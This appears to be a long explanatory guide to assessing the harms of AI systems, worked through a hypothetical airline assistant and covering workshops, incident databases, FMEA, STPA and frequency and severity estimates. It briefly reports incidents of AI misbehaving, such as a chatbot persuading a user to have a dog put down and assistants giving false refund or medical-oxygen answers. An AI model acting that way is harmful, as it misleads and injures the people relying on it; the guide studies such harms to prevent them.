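Workshops let people build on each other's ideas, but in an unstructured meeting some wait for a turn to speak and others keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, adapted two structured methods to address these problems. In *empathy mapping*, a team picks a stakeholder and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues had each team choose one person they could relate to and one they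 could not. In a *futures wheel*, the team writes a change in the middle of a page, such as "most customers now use the chat", and adds rings of consequences around it. The airline could use one to work out how a successful chatbot might lead to a passenger being stuck on hold.

They then ran ten workshops with 54 participants to see whether AI assistance improved the results. It improved the assessment of a chatbot companion but did little for the assessment of a system that allocates donor kidneys, perhaps because assessing the kidney system needs deeper expertise. The airline's assistant has elements of both. AI might well help with ideas about ordinary refunds, but the team should talk about oxygen with the airline's medical desk and passengers who travel with it.

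### Learning from past incidents

Incident records have the advantage of covering things that actually went wrong. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analyses 499 publicly reported incidents involving *generative AI*, which produces text, images, audio or video. The researchers, also at Carnegie Mellon, selected the incidents by hand from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository.

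Two of the researchers began with categories from earlier studies and revised them as they read. They practised together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and met regularly to resolve every disagreement. For each incident they recorded up to two kinds of affected people, up to two harms, and all the failures that seemed to contribute. If a report was unclear about whether anyone was harmed, they assumed someone was. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

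Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, about 40% of the total. *Hallucination*, in which a system presents false or misleading claims as fact, contributed to 56, and improper use to 23. An incident can fall into more than one of these categories. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of fake videos.

For an airline, the breakdown by who was harmed is much more relevant than these totals, which would lead it to worry mostly about fakes and fraud. Among people and organisations that did interact with the system, hallucination was the failure most often tied to harm. The figure for improper use covers only failures to properly review output in work that needs professional training or has industry standards, as when lawyers submitted invented cases to a court. It does not count all overreliance, and would leave out a traveller who believed a false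 refund rule.

An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues examined 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found almost the reverse. The vast majority harmed the person using the system, and most were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI. That may be right, but Velázquez and colleagues also classified their incidents with language models instead of by hand, which could account for some of the contrast.

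Both results depend on which incidents reach the public. Li and colleagues warn of *reporting bias*, since sensational events such as deepfake impersonations may be overreported, while companies have little incentive to publish problems they find in their own products and employees may hide unauthorised use of AI. Small losses are probably underreported too. Few people who overpay for a suitcase will contact a journalist, and many won't know that an AI system misled them. The records also leave out conversations in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can use them to calculate how often an assistant causes harm.

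Slow harms are even harder to find. The people who run the two collections define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden. Li and colleagues point out that declining critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation build up over time, and may fall largely on users. At the airline, call-centre workers who always consult the assistant might forget the baggage rules and stop noticing when it gets them wrong, but this would happen gradually rather than on a particular day.

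*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks named in developers' descriptions of about 460,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with a repository of researchers' concerns and the AI Incident Database. Overreliance and loss of human agency made up 7% of the risks that researchers named, 2% of the recorded incidents and 0.6% of the risks that developers named. Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical limitations. In fairness, someone who publishes a general-purpose model may not know that an airline will use it. These percentages measure attention and publicity, so they can't show how common overreliance is, but they are a good reason to involve people other than engineers in listing a system's possible harms.

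### Getting a language model to propose harms

Several research groups have built tools that suggest possible harms from a short description of a system. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses a table of affected people against types of AI mistake. For each combination, the tool writes the start of a short story in which the reader is the affected person, and crowd workers and a language model complete it. Tantalaki and colleagues use a similar method but begin with types of bias, such as training data that underrepresents part of the population. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for people who are still writing a model's instructions. The tool draws a tree that branches from the system to its possible uses, then to the people involved, then to harms, and the user can edit every branch. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), the newest of these tools, searches 2,034 past incidents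 for those most relevant to a new product, and a language model then writes scenarios showing how something similar could happen.

These tools produce longer and more varied lists. Buçinca and colleagues generated 4,113 harms for five scenarios with 98 crowd workers and the language model GPT-3. The crowd and the model found similar numbers of unique harms but different types, so the combined list was more varied than either alone. GPT-3 is now very old, and a current model might do better. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they believed they would have missed. They also pointed out that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with the work of reviewing them, which may be demanding.

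It is much less clear that the lists are better. In the *Farsight* study, 42 Google employees used the tool, a simpler version of it, or a guide that combined Microsoft's harms modelling with the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. Participants using either version of the tool listed about four more harms on average than those using the guide. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because tool users could select harms the tool had already written. More impressively, they also came up with two or three more harms on a later task without help, while users of the guide showed no improvement.

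Seven raters, four of them co-authors of the paper, then judged how likely and severe the harms were, and found no significant difference between the tools and the guide. The paper concludes that quality stayed the same. But the raters barely agreed. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Ratings that noisy could easily hide a real difference in either direction.

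Tang and colleagues had a language model compare their tool's recommendations with those of a generic method, and it chose the tool's 86.2% of the time. After 21 people had tried the tool, the researchers added 13 features based on their comments, and the figure rose to 91.4%. They checked a sample of the model's judgements against people's, but they had trained the tool on a language model's relevance scores, and the later comparison used criteria drawn from the same user study as the new features. The results are better evidence that the tool finds incidents a language model rates as relevant than that it finds the harms a product will cause.

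None of these studies tested whether the proposed harms later happened. That would be the most convincing test, but also a slow and expensive one. All five AHA! scenarios involve yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, so the airline would need to replace "wrongly approved" and "wrongly rejected" with mistakes like "left out a condition" or "used an old rule". An assessor who starts by looking for bias will probably think of the customer writing in Polish before the invented refund rule. A tool that searches past incidents reflects any bias in which incidents get reported. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises the concern that biases in a model's training data may carry over into the harms it proposes.

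Buçinca and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether to use such a tool at the start or as a later check. Govers and colleagues ran workshops in which participants used AI less while thinking up ideas than while organising them and planning what to do, which supports the later check. They recommend that AI give only hints during the early stage. The airline's team could write its own list first, then ask a language model what is missing, and have a call-centre worker strike out anything that could not happen.

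### Recognising a poor list

A long list of possible harms can still be a poor one. Even a reviewer who knows little about the system can easily spot three kinds of fault.

If the analysis covers only end users, the team has probably skipped the list of stakeholders. For an assistant with a version for staff who take calls, this leaves out every caller.

**Some entries name a harm without its cause.** Rao and colleagues found that developers wrote entries such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", which could describe almost any model. They argue that an entry should state at least the situation and context in which the harm might occur.

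Some lists of possible harms include only public relations problems for the company. Bad publicity can damage a company, but most people its assistant misinforms will never post about it. One participant in the *Farsight* study focused on "protecting the AI company" before using the tool and considered end users afterwards, so this habit seems possible to correct.

The airline could repair some typical entries as follows:

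| Poor entry | Better entry |
|---|---|
| Customers may get a wrong baggage limit. | A call-centre worker reads out an old baggage limit from the assistant. The caller packs accordingly and pays for an extra bag at the airport. |
| Users may suffer financial loss. | The assistant says that bereaved travellers can claim a discount after the flight. A traveller books at full fare, and the airline refuses the claim. |
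| A screenshot of an insensitive reply goes viral. | A customer asks about carrying a parent's ashes and gets a cheerful advertisement for extra baggage. The customer is upset and cancels the trip. |

A reviewer can also check an entry by seeing whether a tester can write a realistic customer question from it. "Users may suffer financial loss" contains almost no detail the tester could use. The tester could write several questions from the entry about oxygen, including one in which a passenger asks how much hand luggage can weigh and only then mentions the cylinder.

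## Tracing how a harm arises

One entry in the airline's list of harms describes a traveller who books at full fare because the assistant promised that they could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. The airline then refuses the claim. To prevent this, the airline has to work out why the assistant would give that answer and why nobody would correct it in time. Safety engineers have two established methods for this. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team considers how each part of a system could fail. In *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a team studies how the parts direct and inform one another, which can reveal dangers that arise even when every part works properly.

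Both methods are easier to follow with a hypothetical example. Suppose the airline used to accept bereavement claims for 90 days after travel. Its policy team puts a stricter rule on the website on a Monday morning, just as the refunds department starts to apply it. The assistant searches a *document store*, which holds a copy of the website's policy pages and refreshes it every Sunday night. On Wednesday a customer asks about bereavement fares, and the model accurately summarises the old page. The customer phones to check, and a call-centre worker confirms the old rule using the staff version of the assistant, which searches the same store. The customer books at full fare, flies, files a claim and gets nothing.

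### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA is the older method, and engineers have used it on the space shuttle and American nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, break it into seven steps. The team lists a system's functions, the ways each could go wrong (its *failure modes*), the effects, the causes, and the controls that might catch the failure. It then calculates a priority for each failure and decides what to do about it. As it works, the team scores how severe each effect is, how often each cause occurs and how hard each failure is to detect, from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst.

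The airline might fill in one row of its worksheet like this:

| Heading | Entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Tell customers the current refund rules | |
| Failure mode | The assistant gives a refund rule that does not exist | |
| Effect | A traveller books at full fare and the airline refuses the claim | Severity: 6 |
| Cause | The search finds no relevant page, and the model produces a likely-sounding rule | Occurrence: 5 |
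| Control | Staff read a small sample of conversations each week | Detection: 8 |

Multiplying the scores gives the *risk priority number*, here 6 × 5 × 8 = 240 out of a possible 1,000. The team does the same for every failure mode and starts with those that have the highest numbers. The occurrence score is only a guess until the airline has estimated how often the failure happens.

A reviewer should check whether a high detection score means that a failure is easy or hard to detect. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale as going from least to most likely to be detected, the reverse of usual practice. A team that used that scale and then multiplied the scores would give higher priority to failures that are easier to catch.

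Even with the scales the right way round, very different failures can end up with the same number:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant invents a refund rule | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 |
| It tells a passenger that an oxygen cylinder can go in hand luggage | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |
| It gives a correct answer but links to the wrong page | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

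The oxygen answer could kill a passenger, while the wrong link wastes a minute. Eighteen combinations of scores multiply to 240. In a manufacturing example from Quality Digest, a defect that can kill a customer scores 10, 8 and 3, and one that causes minor annoyance scores 3, 8 and 10, so both also come to 240. Coarser scales don't help. Another Quality Digest article describes a company that switched to four levels per score, which reduced 64 possible combinations to 16 numbers.

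The scores are ranks, so multiplying them gives a number with no clear meaning. A severity of 6 is worse than a severity of 3, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Manufacturers have long known this, and their older practice required attention to any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product. A newer manual from the car industry bodies AIAG and VDA replaces the multiplication with a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. Under either approach, the airline would deal with the oxygen answer before the other two.

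### When no component has failed

The worksheet shows one way the assistant can give a false refund answer, but not what happened to the customer on Wednesday. The policy team published the new rule on the day it took effect. The store refreshed its copy on schedule, the model summarised its source accurately, and the call-centre worker checked the rule as the airline's procedure requires. The answer was still wrong, so the assistant as a whole failed even though no single component was broken.

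FMEA can also cover the steps of a process. A team that listed "make the new rule available everywhere at once" as a step might well notice the delay. But nobody at the airline is responsible for that step, so it is easy to leave out.

Khlaaf has a more basic objection to using FMEA on AI. The method comes from hardware, where parts break at random and engineers can measure the average time between failures. Software fails systematically, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure until somebody changes the design. Every customer who asks about bereavement claims gets the old rule one week and nobody gets it the next, so an occurrence score of 5 does not describe either week. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) makes a similar point and extends it to people, whose mistakes do not follow a fixed probability either.

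Language models complicate the argument because their answers to the same question vary. The airline could measure how often an answer is wrong and use that rate as an occurrence score. Khlaaf still considers component methods unsuitable because a model's variable behaviour and complexity make it even harder to analyse than ordinary software. She is right that a measured rate doesn't explain the error, but it is a better basis for the score than a guess.

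FMEA is therefore still useful for ranking known failures. If the airline knows of 40 kinds of wrong answer and can fix five this month, a worksheet makes the team compare them on the same grounds and leaves a record that a reviewer can challenge. Khlaaf accepts FMEA as part of a wider assessment of the whole system's behaviour. She names STPA for dangers that come from interactions between parts.

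### System-theoretic process analysis

Leveson and Thomas collect accidents in which no component failed. One happened on Washington state's car ferries. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices worked and disabled them. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the cars.

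STPA has four steps. The team begins by listing *losses*, meaning anything of value that a stakeholder could lose. The airline can take these from its list of harms. Here they are a passenger's money and the time spent disputing a claim. The team then names the hazards that could lead to these losses. The relevant hazard is that the assistant or the call-centre staff give out a refund rule that the refunds department does not apply. The team also sets a boundary around what the airline has some control over, which includes everything a customer hears from the airline before booking but not what travel forums publish about its fares.

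**The control diagram.** Next the team draws who or what directs each part of the system. A *controller* is a person, organisation or piece of software that takes *control actions* and receives *feedback* on the results. It chooses its actions using a *process model*, its picture of the situation, which can be wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded during descent. The vibration produced a false touchdown signal, so the computer's process model changed to "on the ground" and the computer shut off the engines in mid-air.

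The refund case has five controllers, shown here as a table instead of a diagram:

| Controller | Control action | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy team | Updates the refund rule | None about which version the store holds | The assistant reads the live website |
| Document store | Supplies policy pages to the model | None about changes since Sunday | Sunday's copy is current |
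| Model | Gives the rule to a customer or call-centre worker | The person's next message | The pages from the store are correct |
| Call-centre worker | Confirms or corrects the rule | The caller's questions | The staff version is an independent check |
| Customer | Books a fare | A confirmation email that omits the rule, then a refusal after the flight | A discount is available after travel |

Every process model in the table is wrong, and the feedback that could correct it is missing or comes too late. The policy team, for example, will probably learn about the problem from a complaint, weeks after the store has caught up.

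**Unsafe control actions.** The team then considers how each control action could lead to a hazard. STPA has four types of unsafe control action, and all of them apply to updating the refund rule:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The refunds department adopts a new rule, but the policy team never updates the page |
| Provided, but unsafe | The new page allows claims "within 90 days" without saying whether the period starts at booking or after travel |
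| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The new rule reaches the store nearly a week after the refunds department starts to apply it |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The old page stays in the store beside the new one, and the model sometimes uses it |

A full entry names the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the hazard. The entry explaining Wednesday's answer would read: "The policy team updates the refund rule in the store too late, when the refunds department already applies the new rule, so the assistant gives out a rule the airline will not honour."

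**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the team works out how each unsafe control action could come about. For the late update, it might find these explanations:

- The policy team thinks the assistant reads the live website, because nobody mentioned the Sunday copy.
- The store doesn't report which version of a page it holds, so the team has no way to discover its mistake.
- The refunds department chose the start date and an engineer chose the copying schedule, each without knowing about the other's choice.

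The team must also explain why the error costs the customer money. The phone call, which seems a sensible precaution, doesn't catch the error because the worker's answer comes from the same store. The customer hears the wrong rule twice and so has more reason to believe it. An airline that tested only the model would miss this, because the model worked correctly. The team can also use the scenarios to find possible fixes, such as delaying a new rule until the store has it, which the airline can consider when it chooses safeguards.

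### Adapting STPA to AI

STPA developed through work on aircraft, spacecraft and power stations, where people mostly agree on what counts as an accident. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on three AI systems and used what they learned to write a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). One system, in the Netherlands, predicts sepsis in premature babies so that doctors can test for it sooner. Another, under development in Canada, adjusts the insulin dose from an artificial pancreas without a person approving each change. The third case is text-to-image tools that artists use to make storyboards for videos.

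PHASE keeps the four steps, with some changes. It counts poor performance and social harms as losses, along with death, injury and damage. The storyboard analysis, for instance, includes loss of creativity and loss of diversity. PHASE also draws the boundary around the processes of developing and using a system, because developers can control their data and design choices but not exactly what a model learns.

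In the control diagram, a component's role can depend on how people use it. A sepsis alert is information if doctors may ignore it, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. At the airline, a call-centre worker who is free to contradict the assistant can correct its answer, while one who must read it out can only pass it on. If a manager changed that instruction, the analysis would have to change, even though the software stayed the same.

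The search for unsafe control actions needed the least adaptation, though Rismani and colleagues found that what makes an action unsafe often depends more on the social setting than on technical timing. They added a class of loss scenarios in which a system's abilities grow faster than its safeguards, whether through retraining, updates or wider use. Suppose the airline has a filter that looks for English words to spot questions about oxygen, and passes those questions to staff. A model update then makes the assistant much better at Polish, and more Polish speakers start to use it. The filter still catches questions in English as well as before, but misses those in Polish.

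Rismani and colleagues describe this class as unique to AI, which seems a little strong because people also find new uses for ordinary software. But somebody normally has to design a new feature in ordinary software, whereas a model update can add abilities that nobody at the airline asked for or knows about. A team that uses PHASE should therefore repeat its analysis when the model changes, even if nothing else does.

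The sepsis case shows the main benefit of the approach, which is that analyzing the model and the doctor together reveals a danger that an audit of the model alone would miss. Such an audit could find that the alert model has acceptable accuracy, yet a baby could still die because a doctor trusts or misreads an imperfect alert.

None of the three cases is a customer chatbot, so PHASE is still untested on a system with thousands of untrained users who ask whatever they like. The storyboard tools come closest, since they are generative and open to many uses, but their users can spot a bad picture more easily than a customer can spot a false refund rule. The sepsis system was running in the background for research, so the analysis of its clinical use relied on a simulation. One researcher did all three analyses, which were checked by co-authors and outside experts and against the literature.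 The study shows that STPA can be applied to quite different AI systems, but not that two teams would find the same dangers or that those dangers would later cause harm.

PHASE also inherits some weaknesses from STPA. Analysts have to model everything as control and feedback, which is a poor description of two colleagues talking a problem over. Analysts also choose what to include, so a careless team can leave out the people and draw only the software. Rismani and colleagues recommend using several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their results.

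### The cost of a full analysis

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus others, and took much less time and money. They developed the method, and their handbook cites workshop presentations without describing the comparisons, so their report is more a reason to try STPA than proof that it saves time and money.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small system with five components and 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of four types per control action. Each unsafe control action can have four types of loss scenario, which makes 320 scenarios. These are upper limits, since some combinations make no sense, but a team still has to consider a combination before rejecting it.

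Each control action adds 16 scenarios to the total, so a smaller diagram saves a lot of work. The airline's five control actions produce at most 20 unsafe actions and 80 scenarios on this count. PHASE recommends starting at about that size and adding detail later. The airline might analyse refunds and oxygen in full and skip questions about seat colours.

Companies may be unwilling to spend even that much time. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. They found that both FMEA and STPA could give this work useful structure, but company incentives and deadlines got in the way. A research scientist said a product team might call an assessment "nice" and still skip it because it did nothing for the team's performance targets. Participants had only about five minutes' introduction to each method, so their opinions of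 the methods themselves are first impressions.

### Letting a language model draft the analysis

A language model is an obvious tool for filling in hundreds of similar boxes. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023), two experienced analysts judged ChatGPT's answers to 78 questions about a water heater. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers, and something incorrect in 59%. The share of useful answers fell from 83% for the simplest heater to 56% for the most complex. That version of ChatGPT is now very old, so these figures are mainly a baseline.

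Raeisdanaei and colleagues got better results from GPT-4o, a later model, by giving it a picture of the control diagram together with the losses and hazards. They analyzed an aircraft's brakes. Reviewers judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios to be correct and useful.

The score for scenarios is less impressive than it looks. The analysis was about aircraft brakes, but the input included hazards from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios addressed those hazards. The reviewers generously counted all 22 as correct and useful, including one about a satellite that could not collect scientific data. The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen its examples in training.

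The newest work, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), tries to control the drafting more tightly. For every control action, its tool creates a box for each of the four types of unsafe action. To prevent omissions, the model must fill each box or explain why it does not apply. The paper also lists common faults in AI-written analyses, such as citing a nonexistent safety standard, writing a requirement too vague to test, and leaving no record of which prompt produced which result. A reviewer could use these as a checklist.

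The researchers then had models analyse the tool itself. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 18 of the researchers' 21 principles for writing a sound analysis and all 8 for governing the tool, while a weaker pair recovered 12 and 3. This suggests that old results understate what current models can do. But a program scored the output by matching words against the researchers' own list, so the scores measure agreement with the researchers, not how many real dangers a model would find.

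A good draft could still make the finished analysis worse. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that people who start from an AI draft tend to stay within its categories, spend most of their time checking what is there, and doubt any problem that only they have noticed. Managers may also cut the time for the work because the draft took minutes. Siddique builds a mathematical model in which a person working alone finds 85% of the problems and an AI finds 65%. When the AI drafts first, the reviewer finds only about 9% of what it missed:

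0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09 ≈ 0.68

The pair finds 68%, fewer than the person would have found alone. If the person works first and the AI then looks for gaps, the pair finds 90%.

Siddique chose these inputs for illustration rather than measuring them, and the ranking depends heavily on them. The person-first arrangement can't do worse than 85%, because the model lets the AI find more problems but never distract anyone from them. By Siddique's formula, having the AI draft first would do as well as a person alone if the AI were capable enough to find about 84% of the problems by itself. The paper gives this threshold as 74%, which does not follow from its numbers.

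Some measured evidence supports the worry. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. The task was not hazard analysis, but the result makes the person-first order a sensible precaution that takes little effort for a diagram with five control actions.

As with the list of harms, staff would need to check whatever the model adds. A model might well suggest that a policy update could arrive late, but only someone at the airline can confirm that the store refreshes on Sunday nights and that the policy team doesn't know this.

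## Estimating how often and how badly people are harmed

The airline can trace causes to learn why a customer would hear an old refund rule twice and book at full fare, but it still won't know whether this happens to two customers a month or two hundred. It needs at least a rough number before it can decide what to fix first. It also has to compare losses as different as a $400 fare and a serious injury.

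### A formula for frequency

An assessor can estimate how often a harm happens by multiplying four factors:

Expected harms per period = exposure × chance of error × chance the person acts on it × chance the loss is not averted

"Expected" means the long-run average, so the answer can be a fraction.

**Exposure** is the number of times in a given period that people are in a situation where the harm can arise. For false refund rules, this is the number of conversations about refund rules, not all 200,000 conversations a month. The airline can count these conversations in its logs or, before release, estimate their number from a trial. A company that watches only its error rate can miss growth in exposure. In a chatbot example from *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), exposure roughly tripled while harm per exposure fell by nearly half, so total harm rose.

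**The chance of error** comes from testing and depends on what counts as an error. The airline will get a lower rate if it counts only false statements than if it also counts omitted conditions, such as the 48 hours' notice for an electric wheelchair. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by a measured failure rate, and repeats this for several definitions of failure. It also warns that the expected number of failures can differ tenfold or more between models with similar benchmark scores.

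**The chance that the person acts on the error** is estimated from studies of users. It covers anything they do or don't do because of the answer, such as not claiming a refund because the assistant wrongly said they had no right to one.

**The chance that the loss is not averted** depends on whether anything later prevents or reverses it, as the link, the phone call or a refund could have done for Moffatt. An assessor could check past complaints and refund decisions, or phone a sample of customers known to have got a wrong answer. They shouldn't count on customers to object in the chat, because in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failed conversations. Some of those users may have discovered the mistake later, so 79% is not the share who lost something.

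*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes a similar calculation, which multiplies a benchmark failure rate by real-world prevalence and by severity. It points out that current safety benchmarks report only the failure rate.

### Two worked examples

The figures here are illustrative. In the first case, a false refund rule costs a customer $400. In the second, a false answer about medical oxygen leads to a serious injury.

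| | Refund rules | Medical oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 4,000 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 3%, or 120 | 1%, or 2 |
| People who act on them | 60%, or 72 | 60%, or 1.2 |
| Losses that nobody averts | Half, or 36 | 1 in 50, or 0.024 |
| Result | 36 people lose $14,400 a month between them | One serious injury in about 3.5 years |

The last oxygen figure comes from dividing 1 by 0.024, which gives an average of about 42 months between injuries. If injuries happen independently at this rate, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 25%. The airline would therefore have about a 75% chance of getting through its first year without an injury, so such a year would not prove safety.

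About 14 other passengers a year would act on the oxygen answer without being seriously injured, though some would miss their flight. One error can cause several harms, so the estimate needs to list each one separately.

The factors can also depend on each other. Suppose half of the 120 wrong refund answers go to people who must fly tomorrow. Of these people, 90% act on the answer, and nobody averts the loss for 80% of those who do. For the other half, who are planning ahead, the figures are 30% and 20%. Multiplying 120 by the average rates, 60% and 50%, gives 36 people harmed. Calculating each group separately gives about 43 urgent travellers and 4 planners, or 47 in total. The averages give too low a number because the people most likely to act on a wrong answer are also the least likely to have their loss averted. The airline should therefore measure the last factor among people who acted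 on an error, not among all customers.

### Which uncertainty matters most

None of these inputs is known exactly. An assessor can find out which matters most by changing one at a time and leaving the others as they were:

| Factor | Refunds: plausible range | People who lose money each month | Oxygen: plausible range | Average time between injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 3,600 to 4,400 | 32 to 40 | 100 to 400 | 7 years to 21 months |
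| Chance of error | 1% to 6% | 12 to 72 | 0.3% to 3% | 12 years to 14 months |
| Chance of acting on it | 40% to 80% | 24 to 48 | 40% to 80% | 5 years to 31 months |
| Chance the loss is not averted | 25% to 75% | 18 to 54 | 1 in 500 to 1 in 10 | 35 years to 8 months |

For refunds, the error rate contributes the most uncertainty, so the airline should spend its next week testing the assistant. For oxygen, by far the largest uncertainty is how often a passenger who follows the wrong advice gets hurt. Thousands of test questions would not settle that, but the airline's medical desk might be able to narrow the estimate in an afternoon by working out how often check-in staff miss a cylinder and how long a typical passenger can manage without one.

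If every refund factor is at its lowest, about 4 people lose money each month, and if every factor is at its highest, 158 do. Both extremes are unlikely. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the factors vary independently along a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the total has a 90% chance of falling between roughly 8 and 73 people a month. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting only the figure of 36, and the airline can still see from it that the problem is neither trivial nor enormous.

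*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends this kind of interval estimate and requires assessors to write down the reasoning behind each number. A reviewer can then dispute the 60% without disputing the whole result. The method comes from older industries and is harder to apply to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists a lack of past data, poor understanding of the technology and dependence between steps as obstacles. These obstacles justify wide ranges but not leaving out the numbers, because a team that decides what to fix first without written estimates is still relying on unstated guesses.

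Someone must also choose which end of a range to act on. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, explain that a cautious assessor would use the upper end, while one who wanted to avoid unnecessary regulation might use the lower. They warn of *risk hacking*, in which a company picks whichever interpretation suits it. For example, a company that assigns zero probability to any harm it has never observed has a reason to collect very little data. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations. For the airline, that could mean reporting the low, middle and high figures together.

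### Rating severity

A severity scale ranks different kinds of harm on the same set of levels. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's scale covers 13 categories of harm and has five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, ten of the categories come from CSET's work, and the tracker's makers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model applies the scale to about 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database. The model rates each incident separately, so the ratings don't capture harms that build up across many incidents.

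Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a ten-category scale, also adapted from CSET's work, to survey experts. Three of its categories give a sense of the thresholds:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
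| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data of more than 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global loss of privacy |

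If an event caused several types of harm, MIT FutureTech, the group that ran the survey, told experts to use the highest level reached.

By these thresholds, Moffatt's loss was negligible. The airline's refund losses of $14,400 a month would be minor, and so would a permanent brain injury to a passenger who ran out of oxygen. The scale works for comparing a chatbot error with a cyberattack on a power grid, but an airline using it would put nearly everything in the bottom two levels. The airline would do better to define its own levels by what one passenger can lose, which might range from a few wasted minutes, through a lost fare and an injury that needs hospital treatment, to permanent disability or death.

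Even a well-chosen level leaves out some things that matter:

- **Reversibility.** Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, argue that whether a harm can be undone, and how long it lasts, change how serious it is. The airline can repay $400. It can't repay a traveller who stayed at home and missed a funeral because the assistant said there were no bereavement fares.
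- **The number of people affected.** One passenger's oxygen emergency could divert a flight with 180 people on board. Errors can also come in clusters, as with the out-of-date refund page. An average of 36 people a month could mean 36 every month, or 432 in one month and nobody for the rest of the year.
- **Vulnerability.** Losing $400 is an annoyance to one traveller and a month's food to another.

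There is no standard way to include vulnerability. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* notes that there is not yet a practical way to adjust severity ratings when an incident affects vulnerable people. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) includes vulnerability in the likelihood score. Its raters score how likely an answer is to harm a particular user, from 1 to 7, but judge severity on the same scale for everyone. Advising someone with no income to take on major debt is an example of a 7. This works for debt advice but not for the refund case, where the poorer traveller is no more likely to lose the $400 but suffers more from losing it. The airline could avoid the problem by making separate estimates for the groups it is most worried about.

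### What a single score hides

Microsoft's *Identify potential harms*, part of an online course, describes an AI kitchen assistant that could cause harm in two ways. It could give too short a cooking time, making people ill from undercooked food, or it could provide a recipe for a lethal poison made from everyday ingredients. The poison recipe is more serious, but wrong cooking times are likely to be much more common because the assistant is designed for cooking. Microsoft leaves the team to discuss which harm to prioritize, with help from policy or legal experts if necessary.

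No formula can weigh common, mild harms against rare, grave ones until someone decides how many upset stomachs are as bad as one poisoning. A harm that is usually mild can also be grave in rare cases. Undercooked chicken gives most people a bad night but can kill someone who is frail, and an assessor who rates the harm by its typical outcome will miss those deaths.

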